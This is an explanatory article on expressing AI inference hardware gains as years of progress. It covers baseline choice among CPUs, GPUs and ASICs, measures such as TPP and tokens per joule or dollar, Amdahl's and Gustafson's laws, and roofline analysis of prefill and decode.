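# Measuring hardware progress in AI inference: choosing a CPU, GPU or ASIC baseline and converting gains into years

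## Processors, inference and the idea of years of progress

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce outputs, such as a translation, a label for a photograph or the next word of an answer. Training is the earlier stage, when developers adjust the model's internal numbers until the outputs are good enough. Inference runs on several kinds of chip, and people who study the pace of AI often express a new chip's advantage as a number of years of ordinary hardware progress. When Google announced its own chip for neural networks, Jouppi (2016), in *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip*, put the advantage at about seven years. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later equated a thousandfold efficiency advantage over general-purpose processors with 26 years.

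Forecasters want to express gains in years because this lets them compare a single advance with the trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how technologies progress, has used the method on many inventions besides computers. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a record that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now jumps to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so AI Impacts counts a jump of 95 years. The group records every jump of more than ten years and treats those above a hundred as large. It put a 2007 advance in computer chess at a bit over five years. By this method, a new chip that represents two years of progress and arrives two years after the last one is on trend.

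Anyone who produces a figure of this kind has made four choices, whether or not they state them:

- what to count (the measure), for example operations per second, words per second, or work done per watt or per dollar;
- which processor to compare the new one with, including its software and settings (the baseline);
- which model to run, and under what conditions (the workload);
- what yearly rate of improvement to call normal for the baseline's class of hardware (the ordinary rate).

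Jouppi's post uses performance per watt as the measure and Moore's law as the ordinary rate of progress, but it doesn't specify a baseline chip or a particular model. The choice of measure alone can change the answer considerably. *AI chips*, a data page from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year. Computing capacity measured in simple 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6 times.

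### What inference computes

A neural network consists largely of tables of numbers called weights, which stay fixed after training. To run the network, a processor turns the input into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by the first table, an operation called matrix multiplication. It then makes minor adjustments to the result and multiplies it by the next table, and so on.

Suppose an input has three numbers and a table of weights has three rows and two columns. The processor multiplies each input number by the matching weight in the first column and adds the three products to get the first output. It does the same with the second column to get the second output, for a total of six multiplications and four additions. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), gives the general rule that a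 table with *D* rows and *F* columns needs about 2*DF* operations for one input list, and 2*BDF* for *B* lists.

Real tables are much larger. A later chapter of the textbook, *All About Transformer Inference*, uses Meta's language model Llama 2-13B as an example. Each of the model's 40 layers includes three tables of roughly 5,120 by 13,800 numbers, or about 71 million weights apiece. The whole model has 13 billion weights and needs about 26 billion operations for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. The networks that made up most of Google's inference work in 2016 were smaller, with between 5 million and 100 million weights each, according to *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks*, a retrospective on the company's chip.

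Two features of this arithmetic matter for chip design. No output of a table depends on any other output of the same table, so a chip with enough circuits can calculate thousands of them at once. The order of the steps is also known in advance, so the chip spends little effort working out what to do next. (Language models complicate this: they take in a prompt in one parallel pass, called prefill, but write their answer one token at a time, called decode.)

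### What CPUs, GPUs and ASICs spend their transistors on

A central processing unit (CPU) is the main, general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer or server. Because its designers cannot know what programs it will run, much of its silicon is used to fetch instructions, predict which will come next and keep recently used data nearby. According to the *Introduction* to NVIDIA's programming guide, a CPU is designed to finish one sequence of instructions, called a thread, as fast as possible, and to run a few tens of threads in parallel.

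A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a programmable processor that runs thousands of threads in parallel, each slower than a CPU thread. It uses more of its transistors for arithmetic and fewer for caching and control than a CPU does. GPUs began as fixed circuits for drawing three-dimensional scenes, a task that repeats one calculation across many numbers. They gradually became more programmable, and in 2006 NVIDIA released CUDA, software for running other kinds of calculation on them.

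An application-specific integrated circuit, or ASIC, is a chip designed for one class of task. Google's Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, is the best-known example in AI. The first version had a 256-by-256 grid of multipliers that could together perform 65,536 multiply-and-add operations per clock cycle. Its designers left out caches, hardware for predicting upcoming instructions, and most of the other machinery that helps a CPU run unfamiliar programs. The word "accelerator" covers both GPUs and ASICs when they run neural networks.

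In a January 2026 talk, John Hennessy, a computer architect at Stanford, showed how CPUs and TPUs divide their chip area. In a core of Intel's Skylake CPU, cache memory takes 33% of the area, control 30% and computation 21%. In the second-generation TPU, memory takes 44%, computation 39% and control 2%. The figures are not exactly comparable, since Skylake's cover a single core and the TPU's include the circuits that connect the chip to the outside, but the difference in control is too large for that to explain.

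Control uses energy as well as space. Hennessy, citing earlier work by Horowitz, reports that multiplying two 32-bit numbers uses 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while handling one instruction in a modern CPU uses 20 to 40. If each instruction led to a single multiplication, the overhead would use five to eleven times as much energy as the multiplication itself. An accelerator spreads that overhead over far more arithmetic. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* describes a TPU design in which one small control core directs 2,048 general arithmetic units and four large multiplier grids. Fetching a number from memory outside the chip uses even more energy, at 1,300 picojoules or more, which helps to explain why so much of the TPU's area is on-chip memory.

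The difference between GPUs and ASICs has narrowed since 2016. In 2017, NVIDIA added Tensor Cores, circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, to its data-centre GPUs. According to specification sheets, a trillion 16-bit operations now take about 1.0 millisecond on NVIDIA's H100 GPU and 1.1 milliseconds on Google's TPU v6e. Both kinds of chip are in heavy use. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* lists the chips with real deployment as NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, and the designs of Cerebras and Groq. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that NVIDIA alone supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025.

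### Throughput, latency and number format

Throughput is the total work a system finishes per second across all its users, and latency is the time one user waits. Operators can usually increase throughput at the expense of higher latency by having the chip process several requests together as a batch.

The textbook's calculation for Llama 2-13B on eight TPU v5e chips shows the trade-off between total throughput and speed for each user. With one request at a time, each new token takes 5 milliseconds and the system produces 200 tokens a second. With sixteen requests together, each step takes 20 milliseconds and the system produces 788 tokens a second. Throughput roughly quadruples, and so does each user's wait for the next token. These figures are theoretical best cases for long texts, but in practice too, processing more requests together raises both throughput and the wait. Whether the longer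 wait matters depends on the use. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, people a few years ago thought a model was fast enough if it kept up with human reading, at about 10 tokens a second. In the sixteen-request case, each user would still receive nearly 50 tokens a second.

A limit on latency can also change which chip looks better, and by how much. One of Google's applications in the TPU's early years had to return 99 of every 100 responses within 7 milliseconds. Under that limit, the CPU server reached 42% of its unrestricted throughput, the GPU 37% and the TPU 80%. The limit therefore nearly doubled the TPU's advantage over the CPU on this application, although neither chip had changed.

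A number format is the way a chip represents each number, most importantly how many bits it uses. Eight bits can distinguish 256 values and sixteen bits 65,536. Training generally needs more bits, but developers can often round the trained weights to a format with fewer bits, a step called quantisation, with little loss of quality. The weights of Llama 2-13B fill 26 gigabytes at 16 bits and 13 gigabytes at 8. Using fewer bits also makes arithmetic faster. A TPU v5e can perform 197 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 394 trillion on 8-bit ones. Epoch AI's rule of thumb for AI chips in general is that halving the bits roughly doubles the throughput, and it notes that common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. So if someone tests a new chip at 8 bits against an old one at 16, about a factor of two in the result may come from the format.

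### Gains, doubling times and Moore's law

A gain is the ratio of the new system's performance to the baseline's. In a hypothetical example, a CPU server produces 100 tokens a second on some model and a new accelerator produces 800, so the gain is eight. Computer hardware has tended to improve by a constant percentage each year, so the natural way to express its pace is a doubling time, the period in which performance doubles. An eightfold gain is three doublings, which is worth six years of progress if the baseline's class of hardware doubles in performance every two years.

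In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year or two. This prediction became known as Moore's law, and from the 1960s to the 2010s the number doubled about every two years. The law is about transistor counts and not directly about speed, but for decades the two rose together. Robert Dennard described one reason in 1974. If a transistor's width is halved, four fit in the space of one, and if the voltage and current are lowered in proportion, each uses a quarter of the power. Manufacturers could therefore fit more transistors on a chip without making it run hotter.

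Dennard scaling and Moore's law have both weakened. Voltages could not keep falling without making transistors unreliable, and Jouppi dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004. CPU designers then put several cores on a chip, which speeds up only the parts of a program that can run in parallel. If an eighth of the work must run in sequence, adding cores can never make the program more than eight times faster. Growth in transistor counts later slowed too. An Intel Xeon E5 of 2010 had 2.3 billion transistors. Doubling every two years would have given its 2016 successor about 18 billion, but it had 7.2 billion.

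Single-thread CPU performance grew by 52% a year in the 1980s but by only 3% a year in 2018, according to figures from Hennessy and David Patterson that Peake cites. Performance doubles in about 20 months at the first rate and in about 23 years at the second. Meanwhile, Epoch AI finds that raw performance per AI chip has grown about 1.6 times a year since 2015, doubling about every year and a half.

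Because of this divergence, the choice of baseline now matters a lot. When CPUs were improving by 50% a year, the hypothetical accelerator's eightfold gain over a CPU would have equaled five years of progress. At 3% a year, it equals 70. Suppose a current GPU produces 400 tokens a second on the same model. The accelerator is twice as fast, which equals a year and a half of progress at the rate for AI chips. The 70-year figure is extreme because it is based on single-thread speed, which doesn't capture the multiple cores and parallel circuits a CPU uses to run a neural network. Even with a more generous rate for CPUs, the two baselines would give very different answers for the same chip.

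The rate of GPU progress also depends on whether it is measured per chip or per dollar. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) notes that GPU improvements, unlike those of CPUs in the best years of Moore's law, have generally come with higher prices and greater energy use. Performance per dollar has therefore grown more slowly than performance per chip, and Epoch AI estimates that it doubles about every two and a half years. A twofold gain per dollar therefore represents about a year more progress than a twofold gain per chip, if each is converted using the doubling time for its own measure.

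## What to count: operations, tokens, energy and money

Most claims about inference hardware use one of five measures. Peak operations per second and Total Processing Performance describe a chip's theoretical performance, while tokens per second, tokens per joule and tokens per dollar describe its performance when running a real model.

### Peak operations per second

A chip's peak operations per second is its number of multipliers times its clock speed times two, because manufacturers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. The 65,536 multipliers in Google's first TPU ran at 700 million cycles a second, which gives 92 trillion operations a second. Calculating the peak doesn't require running a program, so the figure is available for almost every chip.

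Peak operations per second rises whenever designers add multipliers, even if the memory cannot supply them with data fast enough. *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* modelled changes to a Google TPU. Raising the clock speed, and therefore the peak, by 50% had little effect on the speed of Google's applications, while fitting faster memory, which leaves the peak unchanged, roughly tripled it. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA's more recent H200 differs from the H100 mainly in having 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so a comparison of peak operations would show no difference between them.

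Specification sheets also list several peak speeds. For the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, NVIDIA lists both 1,440 and 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second. The higher figure applies to sparse models, in which the developer has set half the weights to zero in a regular pattern so that the chip can skip them. Other models get the lower, dense figure. At 8 and 16 bits the sheet lists only the sparse figure, so anyone who compares it with another company's dense figure accidentally doubles the apparent gain.

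### Total Processing Performance

US export controls use a measure called Total Processing Performance (TPP), which adjusts for number format. TPP is a chip's peak in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers only dense figures and uses whichever format gives the highest product. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

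TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the format. If the speed doubles each time the bits halve, TPP is the same in every format. Each GPU in the GB200 rack performs 2,500 trillion dense operations a second at 16 bits, 5,000 trillion at 8 and 10,000 trillion at 4, so its TPP is 40,000 in all three. That is 2.5 times the H100's TPP of about 16,000.

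Taking the highest product can mislead when a chip improves in only one format. The GB300, an upgrade of the GB200, performs 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations a second per GPU, according to NVIDIA's figures for the rack, but it is no faster than the GB200 at 8-bit or 16-bit floating-point arithmetic. (Floating-point formats store a number with a movable point, which gives them a wider range than integers.) Its TPP is 60,000, 50% higher than the GB200's, but someone who runs 8-bit models gets none of that increase. For 8-bit integers, the GB300 rack peaks at 24 quadrillion operations a second, one-thirtieth of the GB200 rack's 720 quadrillion.

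TPP also leaves out memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from memory, and the US government has since added a separate limit for it. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters can seek case-by-case approval to sell a chip to China only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is under both limits.

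### When halving the bits is a real gain

Halving the bit length can double a chip's peak operations per second, but that doubling doesn't raise TPP, which multiplies peak operations by bit length. For example, moving a model from 8 bits on an H100 to 4 bits on a GB200 raises the peak from about 2,000 trillion operations a second to 10,000 trillion, a factor of five, while TPP rises by a factor of 2.5.

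If the model's answers are as good at 4 bits as at 8, five is the better estimate of how much the arithmetic has improved, because the user gets equally good results from operations that use less energy and chip area. According to *A Domain-Specific Architecture*, multiplying 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area needed for 16-bit floating-point multiplication, and Google's applications kept their accuracy at 8 bits. Shorter numbers also take less time to read from memory, so they can speed up a model even on a chip whose arithmetic is no faster.

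If the answers get worse, part of the gain comes from delivering an inferior product. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan of SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, report in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) that models lose some quality when NVIDIA GPUs run them at 4 bits instead of 8. Their main comparison uses 8 bits for both the GPUs and Google's TPU v7, which has no 4-bit arithmetic. The TPU often wins that comparison on cost, but NVIDIA's chips keep the lead if they can use 4 bits, so the better choice depends on whether the buyer can accept the loss of quality. One of Google's lessons in McLellan's *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs* (2021) is that some inference tasks need floating-point numbers, so the first TPU's 92 trillion integer operations per second were no use for those tasks.

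A forecaster can check whether moving from 8 bits to 4 makes a model less accurate by running the same test questions in both formats. If the 4-bit model scores no better than a smaller model at 8 bits, the smaller model is the fair comparison, since users could have switched to it without buying a new chip. Even gains that hold up under this check can't continue for long, because only two halvings remain after 4 bits, to 2 bits and then to 1.

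### Tokens per second

Tokens per second reflects the effects of memory, links between chips, software and batch size, which peak figures leave out. It is therefore much closer to the performance users get, but each result holds for only one model under one set of conditions. Producing a token also takes much less computation with a small model than with a large one, so comparing two systems by tokens per second means little unless both run the same model.

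The GB300's uneven improvement is clear in tokens per second. Ibarra and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 397B, a language model whose weights anyone can download, at 8 bits on a B200 and a B300, the GPUs used in the GB200 and GB300 racks. The B200 produced 8,903 tokens a second and the B300 produced 8,925, although the B300 should have been about 50% faster based on TPP.

The reported speed also depends on which tokens are counted. These figures include both input and output, and each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Counting output alone would give a figure a ninth as high, or about 1,000 tokens a second per chip, for the same performance.

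A chip with a high total can also be slow to respond. In this test each user received 20 tokens a second, and the TPU v7 produced 9,364 tokens a second per chip, slightly more than either GPU. But its users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token, compared with 2.4 seconds on the B300. At most other speeds per user, the TPU produced no more tokens than NVIDIA's chips.

### Tokens per joule and the power boundary

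A joule is one watt for one second, so tokens per joule is the same as tokens per second per watt. The difficulty is deciding whether to count the power used by the chip alone, by the chip and its host server, or by the whole facility.

Epoch AI has estimated how much power a data centre with GB200 racks draws at peak, beyond what its GPUs use. The servers draw 1.53 times as much power as the GPUs inside them, because they also contain CPUs and the links between chips. Other computing equipment, such as network switches, multiplies the total by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by another 1.4. Multiplying the three factors gives 2.44, so a GPU that draws 1,000 watts adds 2,440 watts to what the facility takes from the grid.

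The overhead factor cancels out of the gain only if it is the same for the old and new systems. Often it differs, because some of the power used outside the chip stays the same when the chip changes. In Google's own measurements, reported in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. The accelerators used 0.14 watt-hours of this. The rest went to the CPUs and memory in their host servers (0.06), idle machines kept ready for surges in demand (0.02), and cooling and other overheads (0.02).

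Suppose Google installs an accelerator that does the same work with half the energy, and nothing else changes. The accelerators' share falls to 0.07 watt-hours and the total to 0.17. The gain is a factor of 2 (one doubling) when measured at the chip, but 1.4 (half a doubling) when measured at the facility. The facility gain therefore represents half as many years of progress at any given doubling time.

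The energy figure also depends on how busy the machines are. Elsworth and colleagues recalculated it using the method of many earlier studies, counting only the accelerators in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, and got 0.10 watt-hours. Using the average data centre instead raises the accelerators' energy to 0.14 watt-hours, and adding everything outside the accelerators brings the total to 0.24.

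Many inference servers spend much of their time waiting for work. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) assumes in its main forecast for 2030 that inference servers use 20% of their computing capability on average, and that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, the maximum its manufacturer specifies. If power rises in a straight line from idle to full load, a server at 20% draws 36% of its rated power. It would then use 1.8 times as much energy per token as a fully loaded server, which is what most benchmarks test.

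Google's engineers measured performance per watt in two ways in their early work on the TPU. "Total" performance per watt counts the power of the host server, and "incremental" performance per watt subtracts it. The TPU server had a rated power of 861 watts, of which the host accounted for 504. Dividing the server's performance by 861 watts gave the TPU a 34-fold advantage over a CPU server, and dividing it by the remaining 357 watts raised that advantage to 83-fold. The incremental figure suits an owner who is adding cards to servers that would be running anyway. The total figure is more relevant to anyone building a data centre from scratch, because they have to power the hosts too.

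### Tokens per dollar and the price problem

The cost of a token is the hourly cost of a chip divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. For an owner, the hourly cost is based on the total cost of ownership, which McLellan describes as the original price, spread over about three years of useful life, plus electricity, cooling and other running costs.

Purchase prices are hard to compare across companies because NVIDIA sells its chips, while Google and Amazon have mostly kept theirs and rented out access. In August 2026, Epoch AI published an analysis of TPP per dollar of purchase price for the chips sold in each quarter since 2023, and derived a trend of 49% a year. The scores below are for the last quarter of 2025 and use prices from Epoch AI's sales data.

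| Chip | TPP per dollar (H100 = 1) | Price per chip | Whose price it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | about $4,100 | Google's cost to procure the chip |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | about $4,000 | Amazon's cost to procure the chip |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 2.33 | $38,000 to $49,000 | sale price to customers |
| NVIDIA H100 | 1.00 | about $26,000 | sale price to customers |

Almost all of the TPU's advantage over the H100 comes from the price column. Its TPP is about 93% of the H100's, but it costs less than a sixth as much. Around 75% of NVIDIA's price is gross margin, the amount left after the cost of making the chip. Google's cost includes a margin for Broadcom, which supplies the TPU, but no profit for Google. Epoch AI acknowledges that this makes the TPU and Trainium look like better value than they would be for an outside buyer.

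In the table, the TPU leads the GB300 by a factor of about 2.5 (5.88 divided by 2.33). An outside buyer would presumably pay more than Google does. If the GB300's price stays the same, the lead falls to 1.7 when the buyer pays 50% more than Google's cost, and to 1.3 at twice Google's cost. It disappears at about $10,300, or 2.5 times Google's cost, which would give Google a gross margin of 60%. To match NVIDIA's 75% margin, Google would have to charge four times its cost, and the GB300 would then lead by a factor of 1.6.

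Another way to treat the chips alike is to remove the profit margins from both. Epoch AI estimates that a TPU v6e costs $1,600 to $1,900 to manufacture and a B200 about $6,400. Adding $1,500 for the GB300's extra memory puts the GB300 at roughly $7,900. At these costs, the TPU leads by a factor of only about 1.1, well within the error of the estimates. So most of the 2.5 in the table reflects profit margins rather than a lower cost of producing computation.

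Comparing the chips on 8-bit work would favour the TPU. The GB300 scores 2.33 because of its 4-bit arithmetic. On 8-bit work it would score about 1.6, below the 1.76 that Epoch AI gives the GB200, and the TPU's lead at the original prices would be 3.8. The prices exclude servers, which add about 38% to the cost of H100s in one estimate that Epoch AI cites. A few thousand dollars of server equipment per chip would raise the cost of a $4,100 TPU by a much larger percentage than that of a $43,000 GPU.

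SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* gives some evidence of what outsiders pay, though for a newer chip, the TPU v7. It puts Google's cost of owning and running one at $1.03 an hour. At that cost, the chip produces 130% more tokens per dollar than a B300 in the test with 20 tokens a second per user. At the cost to a large AI lab that buys TPUs, the lead is 96%, which implies that the lab pays about 17% more per hour than Google. This markup is far smaller than the one needed to erase the v6e's lead, but it applies to the full cost of ownership, including electricity, so the markup on the chip alone is probably larger.

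Customers who rent by the hour face different prices. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) lists the TPU v6e at $2.70 an hour. At that rate, rent would pass Google's $4,100 in about two months, though it also covers power, servers and buildings. The article cites Google's own benchmarks, which give the v6e roughly four times the price-performance of an H100. Yet AIGazine, a news site, reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran Llama 3.3 70B, a million tokens cost $5.13 on the TPU and $1.06 on the H100, mainly because the TPU's throughput was low at the speed tested. This is a second-hand account of a single test, but it shows that a chip with a large lead in TPP per dollar can still cost more per token.

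### Choosing a measure for the question

Where electricity is the limit, as at a site with a fixed grid connection, the right measure is tokens per joule for the whole facility, including idle machines. If every prompt used Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours, a 100-megawatt site could answer about 417 million prompts an hour. Using the narrower figure of 0.10 watt-hours would raise that estimate to one billion.

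Where money is the limit, the measure is tokens per dollar at the price the buyer will pay. Google's internal cost is the right price for forecasting what Google can afford to run, but not what a start-up that rents its chips can afford. Gains in energy efficiency and cost can differ even for the same pair of systems. Converge Digest, citing SemiAnalysis data, reports that the GB300 rack achieves up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt of NVIDIA's previous generation, Hopper, but reduces cost per token by a factor of only up to 35. Both figures are best cases, and they differ by about half a doubling.

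For applications that need a minimum speed for each user, such as live conversation, the forecaster should compare tokens per second or per dollar only among systems that reach that speed. The cheaper system can change as the required speed rises. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, the GB300 rack costs $0.009 per million tokens at the slowest of three speeds, compared with $0.037 for B300s in ordinary servers. At the fastest speed, the rack costs $0.179 and the B300s cost $0.121.

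TPP and dense peak operations remain useful for new chips that nobody outside the manufacturer has tested, and for long historical series, since nobody has run today's models on most older chips. For a current chip with published test results, tokens are the better unit.

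## What parallel work implies for the choice of baseline

A gain in tokens per second depends on how much of a job a chip can do in parallel. An accelerator speeds up matrix multiplication and does little for the rest of a program. Even on matrix multiplication, it reaches full speed only if it has enough arithmetic to do for each byte it reads from memory. Because of these two limits, a GPU can be 13 times faster than a CPU on one job and 45 times faster on another that uses the same model.

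### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the speedup of a whole job when only part of it gets faster:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original running time spent on the part that gets faster, and *s* is the factor by which that part speeds up. However large *s* becomes, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*), because the rest of the job takes as long as before.

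The law matters for AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps and use tools along the way, such as searching the web or running code they have just written. Suppose a task takes 100 seconds on a CPU, 80 for the model's own computation and 20 for the tools. An accelerator that runs the model 100 times faster cuts the 80 seconds to 0.8, but the tools still take 20, so the task takes 20.8 seconds and runs only 4.8 times faster. Doubling the accelerator's speed would save another 0.4 seconds, or about 2%.

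A hundredfold gain is 6.6 doublings and a 4.8-fold gain is 2.3. The gain on the model alone therefore converts to almost three times as many years as the gain on the task, whatever doubling time a forecaster uses. The gain on the task depends heavily on the model's share of the time, which is 80% in this hypothetical example. The task would run 17 times faster if that share were 95%, and twice as fast if it were half. The share probably varies a lot in practice. According to Artificial Analysis, coding agents run for hundreds of turns and alternate between reasoning, tool calls and code edits.

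The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM who doubted that machines with many processors would be worth building. Amdahl (1967) observed that "housekeeping", the work of managing data, had made up about 40% of the instructions in real programs for a decade. He thought a specialised machine might cut this share by a factor of two, but probably not by three. Because the housekeeping had to run in sequence, it would limit any parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one. His paper contains no equations, and the formula is a later restatement of his argument.

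### Gustafson's reply

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people who get a larger machine usually give it a larger problem. His group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. Serial work made up 0.4% to 0.8% of the running time, so Amdahl's formula would limit the speedup to between about 110 and 200, but the group reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. They had enlarged the simulations to suit the machine, and the serial work, such as loading the program, had not grown.

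Gustafson's version of the formula holds the running time constant and lets the amount of work increase:

scaled speedup = (1 − *p*) + *ps*

In this formula, *p* is the parallel part's share of the time on the new machine. Suppose the agent's user is still willing to wait 100 seconds, of which the accelerator spends 80 running the model and the tools take the other 20. With a CPU, the model would take 8,000 seconds and the tools would still take 20, so the gain is about 80-fold.

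Whether 80 or 4.8 is the better figure depends on what the agent does with the extra computation. If it reasons for longer between tool calls, the tools take no more time and Gustafson's figure of 80 applies. If it takes more steps and calls a tool at each one, tool time grows with the computation and the gain is 4.8.

For an operator who serves thousands of agents, Amdahl's limit applies to each user's wait but not to total throughput, because the accelerator can work for one agent while another waits for a tool. The accelerator can deliver its full hundredfold gain in throughput if the operator has enough CPUs to run a hundred times as many tools. AMD similarly argues in ITPro's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* that the databases, web servers and caches that support agents run on CPUs, and that the load on them rises with the number of agents. AMD, which sells those CPUs, goes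 further than its evidence when it concludes that they set "the ultimate ceiling" on the number of agents. But the need for more CPUs does follow from the arithmetic.

### The roofline model

Amdahl's law takes *s*, the speedup of the parallel part, as given. For a neural network, *s* depends mainly on arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves from memory. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, proposed a simple model of the relationship:

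attainable speed = the smaller of (peak operations per second) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph of speed against intensity, the line rises until it reaches the chip's peak speed, then stays flat. The chip is memory-bound where the line rises, because its arithmetic circuits are idle part of the time until data arrives. Once the line is flat, the chip is compute-bound and faster memory would not help.

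Each GPU in NVIDIA's GB200 rack has a peak of 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and a memory bandwidth of 8 trillion bytes a second. The corner is the ratio of the two, 625 operations per byte. On a task with an intensity of 2 operations per byte, the GPU can perform at most 16 trillion operations a second, or 0.3% of its peak.

Both limits come from specification sheets, and real chips fall short of them. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* therefore recommends measuring each limit on the chip itself. In its hypothetical example, one chip's rated peak is 25% higher than another's (2,500 versus 2,000 trillion operations a second), but both reach 1,800 trillion in tests.

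### Prefill and decode

The two stages of a language model's work have very different intensities. In decode, when the model writes its answer, the chip reads every weight for each new token but uses each one for only one multiplication and one addition. At 8 bits, a weight is one byte, so the intensity is 2 operations per byte. If the chip processes 16 requests together, it reads each weight once and uses it 16 times, which raises the intensity to 32. In general, the intensity of decode at 8 bits is about twice the batch size.

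In prefill, the chip processes all the tokens in the prompt at once. Processing a 1,000-token prompt has an intensity of about 2,000, even for a single user. Prefill is therefore usually compute-bound, while decode is memory-bound unless the batch is large.

Some operators now run prefill and decode on separate machines. *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*, by Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov, describes how Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, does this for the models it hosts. When one machine handles both stages, they delay each other and leave parts of the GPU unused. With separate servers, Cloudflare can tune each group for its stage, add more of whichever type it needs, and use different kinds of chip. A company that buys a chip only for decode should compare it with the hardware that currently runs its decode, regardless of the new chip's prefill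 speed.

### One CPU, one GPU and a 70-billion-parameter model

One can use the roofline model to estimate the gap between a CPU and a GPU from their specifications. AMD's EPYC 9965, a server CPU with 192 cores, has twelve memory channels that together supply 614 billion bytes a second. Each core can perform 256 8-bit operations per clock cycle, so at the chip's base speed of 2.25 billion cycles a second, its peak is about 111 trillion operations a second. One GPU from the GB200 rack has 13 times the memory bandwidth and 45 times the peak.

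Both chips run a language model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits. They must read 70 gigabytes for each decode step and perform 140 billion operations for each token. With a single request, the CPU can generate at most 8.8 tokens per second and the GPU 114, because each token requires reading all the weights once. Larger batches give the following limits.

| Requests processed together | CPU, tokens per second | GPU, tokens per second | GPU's lead |
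|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 114 | 13 |
| 16 | 140 | 1,830 | 13 |
| 90 | 790 | 10,300 | 13 |
| 200 | 790 | 22,900 | 29 |
| 320 | 790 | 35,700 | 45 |

For batches of up to about 90 requests, both chips are memory-bound and the gap equals the ratio of their memory bandwidths. The CPU reaches its peak at that point, while the GPU continues to gain until about 312 requests. Beyond that, the gap equals the ratio of their peak operations per second. The gap between these two chips therefore varies with batch size by a factor of 3.5, or nearly two doublings.

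The GPU's speed advantage also depends on the mix of input and output, even with one user. If a request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, both chips spend most of their time on decode, and the GPU is about 14 times faster. If the output is only 100 tokens, as in a short summary, prefill takes nearly half of the CPU's time, and the GPU is about 20 times faster.

The table leaves out the time spent reading the KV cache, where the chip stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to process them again at every step. Each request has its own cache, so a larger batch does not reduce the amount of data the chip must read per request. In Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the cache takes about 164 kilobytes per token at 8 bits, or 1.3 gigabytes for a text of 8,000 tokens. For each token of output, the chip must read those 1.3 gigabytes and perform about 160 billion operations,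 so the intensity cannot rise above about 123 operations per byte, however many requests the chip combines. Both chips remain memory-bound at that intensity, and the GPU's lead in decode stays 13-fold at every batch size. The 45-fold gap applies only to prefill and to large batches of short texts.

Choosing a different CPU also changes the result. Intel's Xeon 6980P has matrix multiplication circuits in each of its 128 cores, which give it a peak of about 524 trillion 8-bit operations a second. With the fastest memory it supports, its bandwidth is 845 billion bytes a second. The GPU leads it by a factor of about 9.5 on both measures, so the gap between these two chips happens to be almost the same at every batch size. On large batches, comparing the GPU with "a server CPU" could give a factor of 9.5 or 45, depending on whether the CPU is the Xeon or the EPYC. The 45 would fall to 34 if all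 the EPYC's cores could sustain a clock speed of 3 billion cycles a second.

Measurements on real systems confirm how much batch size matters. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Chip comparison* covers a family of models with a trillion weights each on NVIDIA's GB300 rack. The rack produced 731 tokens a second per chip with about 26 requests at once, 1,685 with about 68, and 10,203 with about 1,202. Over that range, the cost per million tokens fell from $0.88 to $0.06. If someone compared the GB300 at its largest batch with an older chip on a small batch, batch size alone could multiply the gain by 14.

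### When a CPU is the right baseline

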